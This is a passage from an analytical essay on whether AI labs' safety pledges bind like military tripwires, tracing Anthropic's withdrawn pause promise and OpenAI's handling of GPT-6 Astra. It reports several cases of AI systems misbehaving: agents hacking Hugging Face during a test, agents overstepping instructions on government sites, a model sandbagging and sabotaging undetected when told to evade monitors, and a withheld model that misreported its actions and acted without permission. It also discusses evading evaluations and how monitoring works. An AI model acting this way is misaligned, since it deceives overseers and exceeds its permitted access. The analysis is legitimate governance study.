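The attackers in these scenarios had not harmed the American troops, so the experiment left out the step on which Schelling's argument depends. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) included that step in two experiments where troops came under attack. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and participants' answers suggested a desire for revenge more than concern about America's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023), which also used two kinds of survey experiment, concluded that the effect is at best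 far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. Tomz's participants, however, disapproved more of a president who abandoned a threat when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting.

The surveys make it hard to argue that a few deaths would force a president into war. But participants in all these surveys were reacting to a few lines of text, and real deaths might move them more. Presidents may also overestimate public anger, in which case a garrison could still force them to fight.

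Allies seem to share these doubts. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defense experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about four kinds of American support: tripwires, forces large enough to fight, temporary shows of force and forces kept offshore. The experts felt safest with forces that could fight. Mastro replied in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* that whether a deployment is a tripwire depends on how much danger the soldiers are in, given what the enemy can do, and not on how many soldiers there are. The surveys measured how safe allies feel, not whether an enemy would attack.

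### Two meanings of "tripwire"

In AI policy, "tripwire" usually means a capability threshold, as in Karnofsky's "tripwire capability". A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but the result doesn't force a response. Executives can pause, ask for another test or rewrite the policy.

Writing about American troops in Europe in 1961, Glenn Snyder described the difference between detecting an attack and being committed to respond to it. The troops were there to draw the United States into a war more surely than a treaty could. They weren't needed to detect a Soviet invasion. An AI threshold only detects a danger, and the company can still ignore the warning.

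To work like Schelling's garrison, an AI arrangement would have to make it very hard for a developer to carry on after its model crossed the threshold. Outsiders would need to be in place before the dangerous model existed, since a developer that already has a valuable model has less reason to let them in. Evaluators working inside labs could fill this role, but only if their findings triggered a response. Like the American ships near the Dachens, they would achieve little if the developer could wait for them to leave.

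The trigger must also be outside the developer's control, which it isn't when the developer runs its own tests. If the Soviet army had attacked an American garrison, the president could not have decided that no attack had occurred.

Finally, the response has to be hard to stop. An AI arrangement could improve on Berlin, where the response depended on public anger and a president's willingness to act. A contract can require a supplier to cut off a developer's computing power whether or not anyone is angry. A developer that expects this has a strong reason to finish its safeguards early, just as the Soviet Union had a reason to leave Berlin alone.

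### Testing an invented arrangement

Suppose a developer trains its models on chips in another company's data center, and both companies sign a contract with an independent lab to test every new version. If a version crosses the threshold before the promised safeguards are working, the data center company must switch off the developer's chips for eight weeks. If it doesn't, it owes $500 million to a public fund.

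The developer normally pays the data center $40 million a week for the chips, so switching them off for eight weeks costs the data center $320 million. If a breach has an 80 percent chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is 0.8 × $500 million, or $400 million. This is more than the data center loses by switching off the chips, so it keeps its promise.

But the developer can offer the data center money to cheat. In the earlier invented example, skipping an eight-week wait was worth $800 million to a developer whose rival had already moved. A secret payment of $200 million would raise the data center's gain from cheating to $520 million, which is more than the expected penalty. To outweigh any offer the developer could afford, the expected penalty would have to exceed the $320 million in lost fees plus $800 million. The penalty itself would then have to be more than $1.4 billion.

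The developer and the data center might also agree to amend the contract openly, and the lab might consent if the developer funds it. Someone with no share in the profits, such as a regulator, would need the power to veto changes. Otherwise the developer could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, much as a government can withdraw its soldiers from danger.

A developer could also evade the tripwire by training the model in a different data center, or by training it to perform badly on the lab's tests. It might also copy the finished model to other computers before the chips shut down, the equivalent of a *fait accompli*. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover all the developer's computing and require tests during training, while the model is still in the data center.

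The chips could stop at each stage of training unless the lab renews its permission, instead of running until somebody switches them off. This would make the response faster and more reliable, because any delay would keep the model on hold and nobody would have to carry out an unwelcome order like the one the Greek generals refused.

The drawback is false alarms. If the lab wrongly reports a danger in 5 percent of its tests, a developer that goes through ten tests has about a 40 percent chance of at least one needless shutdown (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Each shutdown could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would want a way to cancel one, just as governments want a way out of the wrong war. An outside panel could hear an appeal within a few days while the chips stayed off. That would catch some of the lab's mistakes without returning the decision to the developer, though everyone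 who wanted the model released would then put pressure on the panel.

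## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic set the thresholds for its promised pause, judged whether its models had crossed them, and could rewrite the rules. When it made the promise, no outside lab was running the tests and no supplier was ready to switch off its chips. Anthropic kept the promise in its policy for almost two and a half years, then withdrew it before it had ever required a pause. Every version of the policy is public, so outsiders can trace how the promise changed.

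### The wording of September 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its model Claude 2 at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own precautions for storing and releasing a model.

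Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could take the corresponding precautions. Scaling meant making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods.

The company would test a model every three months, and each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the precautions for storing the model weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. The next step depended on what it found:

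| Finding | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious | Write new tests and amend the policy, then resume training |
| The model was close to the next level | Resume only after defining that level and putting its storage precautions in place |
| The model had already passed the next level | Lock down the model at once and decide whether to delete it |

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made its promise to pause more believable, because a company with money in reserve has less to gain from rushing out its next model.

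The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company and no veto over amendments. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental and could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

Competition from an ordinary rival did not excuse Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower a model's safety level if the world's defenses improved, but that the danger other companies' models pose "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

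### Revisions before 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024. It was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. But if the required safeguards were not ready, executives could now avoid a pause by approving interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete it. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as one it could not yet secure.

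Under a competitor clause in another footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards crossed a threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that lowering them would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Thirteen months earlier, the company had refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as a reason for lower standards. It omitted the new clause from its published list of the most notable changes in version 2.0.

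In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. The new policy required full testing every six months instead of every three.

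Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to get help by tricking a public model than by recruiting one of the few employees able to steal the model.

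That same month, the company activated its level 3 protections for the first time. It wasn't sure that its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. This was the closest the original promise came to a test. Anthropic did what it had said it would, though it had just made the security standard easier to meet. It did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready and it considered their cost reasonable. Outsiders learned that Anthropic would add safeguards when a threshold required them, but not whether it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

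### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards lagged. It listed its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for AI that can dramatically speed up research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze detailed records of its AI development, and test its models' behavior systematically. It does not promise that these measures will be enough, though it did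 keep the level 3 protections already in place.

The company added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and reports whether it has met them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in the report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

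Anthropic must also have an outside expert review a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes an assessment, but cannot stop a release.

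Some promises to delay survive in Appendix A of the policy, which covers competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary |
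| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These are the situations in which waiting hurts Anthropic least. A clear leader can delay somewhat without losing its lead, and a company whose rivals are all careful is less likely to fall behind. The promise does not cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the temptation to rush is strongest. Like an alliance limited to certain enemies, it is easier to keep than the old promise but protects less. It is also hard to check because, as Anthropic concedes, the company will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in.

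In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe the revision as a change of starting point. They say the company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

### Later versions and the first results

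Anthropic revised the policy again several times in 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Defined the research threshold as a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Required regular briefings for the Trust |
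| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Refined how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 followed on July 8 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's (2026) policy page. Version 3.2 strengthened outside accountability the most, because it gave people with no financial stake in the company some control over who checks its work.

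Some evidence suggests that goals can get safety work done without the threat of a pause. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it rewards for finding them. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on October 6, after building an automated system and comparing the system's findings with the researchers'. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself. Meeting a goal early also doesn't show what the company would do if it missed one with a valuable model ready for release.

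### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it, which its critics dispute. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

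In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

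The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that American politics now favored competitiveness over safety. It did count as successes the laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. It added that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, citing the research organization RAND, which had described security strong enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

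Ambiguous thresholds do not by themselves justify dropping a pause, because a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can act as though it is, as Anthropic did in 2025. Ambiguity matters because persuading others to stop becomes harder when the thresholds are unclear, so this argument depends on competition. The difficulty of meeting the highest standards is also a weak reason on its own, since Anthropic had made the promise for exactly those cases in which its safeguards fell behind its models.

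Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. As Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning, a separate argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious flaw in any policy under which a company tests its own models. Anthropic could have addressed it by keeping the pause and having somebody else do the testing, but itRemoved the pause and continued to test its own models.

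### Whether this was a broken promise

Anthropic's board had always had the power to amend the policy, so the company could drop the pause without violating the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, nevertheless argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on. His evidence is largely how employees had described the policy. When someone complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course.

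Hubinger answered that he had said the text made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, said that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

The 2023 text supports both sides. Anthropic had said that it would update the policy as it learned more. But it had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and dropping the pause was not incremental. The 2024 competitor clause let the company lower its safeguards, but only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking that clause.

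On the fairest reading, Anthropic followed its rules but withdrew a promise it had encouraged people to treat as firm. Some of its harshest critics agree that it was right to withdraw it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Those who withdraw a promise can be right to do so and still deserve to lose some trust, because otherwise people could make promises without risking anything.

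Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly. He thought this showed more integrity than breaking the promise silently later, and especially more than altering the policy just before releasing a model. Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind when the time came to pause. It could keep the promise and then use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, though they worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own.

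An open revision is better than a secret breach mainly because other people can respond to it. Anthropic published its new terms and denied nothing, unlike the Soviet Union over its radar at Krasnoyarsk. But it announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force, whereas the United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Employees, customers and regulators therefore had no public notice period in which to object while the old promise still applied. Anthropic had previously committed to publishing changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day.

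### What had changed since 2023

Leeds linked broken alliance promises to changes in power and in who decides, and Anthropic had mainly undergone the first. In 2023 the company's best model was Claude 2, which it considered no more dangerous than its competitors' models. By early 2026, Mowshowitz described its models as "very clearly the frontier", so a pause would have put much more at risk. Karnofsky had arrived after the original promise, but Dario Amodei, a co-founder, still ran the company, and no new management had come in and rejected its predecessors' policy. The case fits Leeds's finding, although a single case cannot confirm it.

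Little of what Anthropic cited was strictly new information. It knew in 2023 that rivals might be careless, since it had written a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom". It had also called the testing of dangerous capabilities a young field and warned that higher safety levels might require technical breakthroughs. Over the next two years it learned that better tests had not arrived in time and that governments were not going to solve the problem soon, but it had already known it was taking those risks.

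Williams and Freund nevertheless reacted somewhat like the survey participants who judged a leader less harshly after reading about new information. They first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, mainly because of the lost pause, and became more positive as they studied the reasons and the new reports. They also said they had never thought a pause likely. Withdrawing a promise loses little trust among experts who already doubted it.

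### The threshold finding of November 2026

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the company's disclosures about its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met.

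Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

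The finding came eight and a half months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The old policy might have required a pause at this point. Under version 2.0, a doubling in the pace of progress counted whether Anthropic had observed it or only projected it. Anthropic expected to then need security strong enough to prevent theft by states, and a strong argument that its models were not pursuing harmful goals of their own. Without the required safeguards, it would have had to restrict its work. Whether the policy would have required a pause is far from certain, because version 2.0 left the details for later and measured progress in effective computing power instead of overall capabilities.

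Under the new policy, reaching the threshold calls for the security research, record-keeping and testing in Anthropic's own plan. The company would have to delay only if a situation in Appendix A also applied, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

Anthropic would have no violations under the rules used to score alliances, even though its promise to pause was no longer in force by the time it was most likely to matter.

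The finding also gives some support to the argument about honest measurement. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for more evidence if declaring the threshold met could have stopped its work shortly before it sold shares. Without that consequence, it announced the finding before any of its current models had clearly reached the threshold. Securities law may have mattered as much, since a company can be liable for misleading investors about a risk it knows of. Either way, the public got an earlier warning, but it restrained the company less than it might have under the old policy.

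### What the change cost Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced a statement ending with the charge that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted the company's safety branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic went public the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that the offering raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24.

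*The MisAnthropic Statement* was only partly a penalty for the February revision. It also accused Anthropic of racing to build dangerous technology and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its charge that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" does not fit version 3.0, which the company announced and explained at length. The charge better describes the competitor clause that Anthropic added in a footnote in 2024.

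The statement's signers disagree about how fast AI should be developed, whereas the complaints after Suez came mostly from people who had wanted force all along. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signers included Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" is a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development halted, also signed. People who never wanted a pause have no reason to regret losing one, so they may be objecting to the gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct, which is closer to an audience cost in Fearon's narrow sense. But some signers run AI companies of their own, and others may dislike the regulation that Anthropic supports.

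Dropping the promise to pause may have hurt Anthropic even though its share sale succeeded. Nobody knows how much the company would have raised had it kept the promise, and investors had little reason to object to losing a pause that would have delayed their profits. The offering price is also a poor guide to whether talented people have declined to work at Anthropic, or whether regulators and rival labs now trust it less.

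Mowshowitz argues that the main damage is to later promises, because each withdrawn assurance makes the next one harder to believe. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled hearing from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did push the frontier, supporters pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published in the month of the share sale, calls for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Rivals and governments will be slower to accept limits if they doubt that Anthropic would keep to them.

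Ordinary shareholders will have little say in whether Anthropic weakens its safety policy further. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. The board must approve any change to the policy, so the trustees could in principle appoint directors who would refuse to weaken it. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Trust can therefore protect the policy only if at least some of these people, who would benefit from changing it, decline to overrule the trustees.

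## OpenAI's safety framework when its highest threshold was reached

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached the highest danger level in the company's policy. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, still had a pledge to halt development at the time. No other AI pledge has come as close to the kind of test an alliance faces in war. OpenAI stopped some of its training, added safeguards and released the model on September 3, just under four weeks after first warning how dangerous it might be.

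### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took its place in April 2025. It deals with AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas. In simplified form they are:

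| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help people with basic training make known weapons | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological one with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful software flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
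| AI self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automate AI research fully, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must keep a High model secure while developing it and have effective safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so for all three areas the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

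That promise is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard itself and can end the halt by finishing it. The 2023 version barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the new version "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that the company had not yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities. But OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

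OpenAI makes every decision under the framework itself. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside testers take part only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

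### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it may lower them only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
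- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. But it is stricter than the one Anthropic added in 2024, which did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the careless rival. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had no comparable list of conditions. The company described the framework's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

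Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models other companies have already released. A rival's careless release could therefore make it easier for OpenAI to release its own model without invoking the competitor clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarize or redact it, so readers might not learn how much the rival's model influenced the decision.

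### From the first pause to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its agents, while taking a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI immediately paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

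On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused only the work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On August 18, OpenAI publicly described the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and added that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This timing made the pause look like a response to the Critical finding. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, and OpenAI's later account also ties it to the Hugging Face attack.

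The company restarted the large run on August 28. If it stopped that run in July with the others, the run had been idle for at least four weeks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

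Between July and September, OpenAI isolated risky training runs from the internet, encrypted stored copies of Astra and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a substantial installment cost in the terms of costly signals.

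The company released Astra on the grounds that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough to satisfy the framework. It relied heavily on comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test, with some or all safeguards removed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks | 56% | 0% |

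OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Other findings make these encouraging results harder to rely on. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had mostly done this under instruction. Much of the case for releasing Astra rested on the absence of observed failures, but six days after the release OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this absence did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

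### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The April 2025 text still governed these decisions. In August and September, OpenAI used that version's definition of Critical almost word for word. On August 18 it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, so it had not yet made the update. Earlier in 2026 it had published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

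| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the text required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some training after the Hugging Face attack | No halt, because OpenAI had not found any model to be Critical | Did more than it had promised |
| August 7 | Paused part of the work on Astra | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified a standard | Added safeguards; whether it owed a full halt is disputable |
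| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating | An update to the framework beforehand, which OpenAI "expected" to make | Missed its own expectation |
| September 3 | Released Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Kept, on OpenAI's own evidence |

The hardest question is whether OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra in August. On a strict reading, it should have, because the model presumably had its dangerous abilities before the tests confirmed them, and the company kept developing it while still writing the rules. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra as Critical, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it did. The framework's text supports that reply, since it does not require the company to publish its standard for safeguards or have anyone approve it. OpenAI also deserves credit for acting once it could no longer rule out the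 danger, which the framework did not clearly require.

So OpenAI neither amended the framework nor clearly breached it, but the promise it kept was modest. The episode shows that the company will delay valuable work for weeks and pay for new safeguards, but not what it would do if adequate safeguards took a year. OpenAI's posts also include no outside confirmation of which training runs stopped or when.

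The accident at Hugging Face, which caused the clearest pause, exposed a gap in the framework. At the High level, the framework focused on what a company must do before release, but these agents did their damage during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied all of them to research.

Who interprets the framework's text may matter more in future. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. Violating the California law could cost the company millions of dollars, so the exact wording of a company's safety policy now has legal consequences.

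Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, the former board member whose paper had caused friction with Sam Altman, responding favorably to the August announcement. Toner argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long a delay lasts. That test is sensible, but the company that decides how much time is enough is also under commercial pressure. Several of the people best placed to object had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

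### The model OpenAI did not release

Three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It set no date and named no one outside the company to judge whether it had met that condition.

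On September 28, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had hoped to release in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

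Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than anything OpenAI did in August, because the company gave up a planned release that it could have made. The sacrifice was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable than the one it withheld. The company also had reason to look careful, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was by then discussing a joint pause with rivals.

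OpenAI halted the rollout because it objected to how the model behaved, and its safety staff persuaded the leadership to listen. The decision didn't depend on a capability threshold. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the outcome in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

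In November the company described some more automatic protections. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), it now trains models in an environment without internet access, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research run to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. The automatic stop resembles a real tripwire more than the August rule did, because nobody has to decide whether the alarm is serious. But OpenAI can still restart the run or remove the mechanism.

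### How competitor clauses can unravel

OpenAI did not mention careless rivals when it explained why it released Astra, so the competitor clause remains untested. The clause resembles the Triple Alliance's condition that an attack be unprovoked, because the party that wants to be released judges whether the condition has been met. But under the law of treaties, a serious breach by one party can release the other, whereas a competitor clause releases a company because of what a rival does, even if that rival never promised anything.

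The clause makes a promise cheaper to keep. In the earlier invented example, waiting eight weeks cost a developer $400 million if no rival had moved and $800 million if one had. If the two cases are equally likely, an unconditional promise costs $600 million on average. A clause that excuses the developer from waiting whenever a rival has moved reduces the average to $200 million. If the developer would have given in to competition anyway, the clause also makes the promise more honest, because the public learns in advance when the promise will not protect them.

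The clause causes trouble when rivals have it too. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each stop 90 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse. Each may weaken its safeguards if the other's are worse, but must stay at least 2 points ahead. Neither can see all of the other's precautions, so each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points.

| Move | Company | What it believes the other stops | Its own new level |
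|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 80 | 82 |
| 2 | Birch | 72 | 74 |
| 3 | Alder | 64 | 66 |
| 4 | Birch | 56 | 58 |

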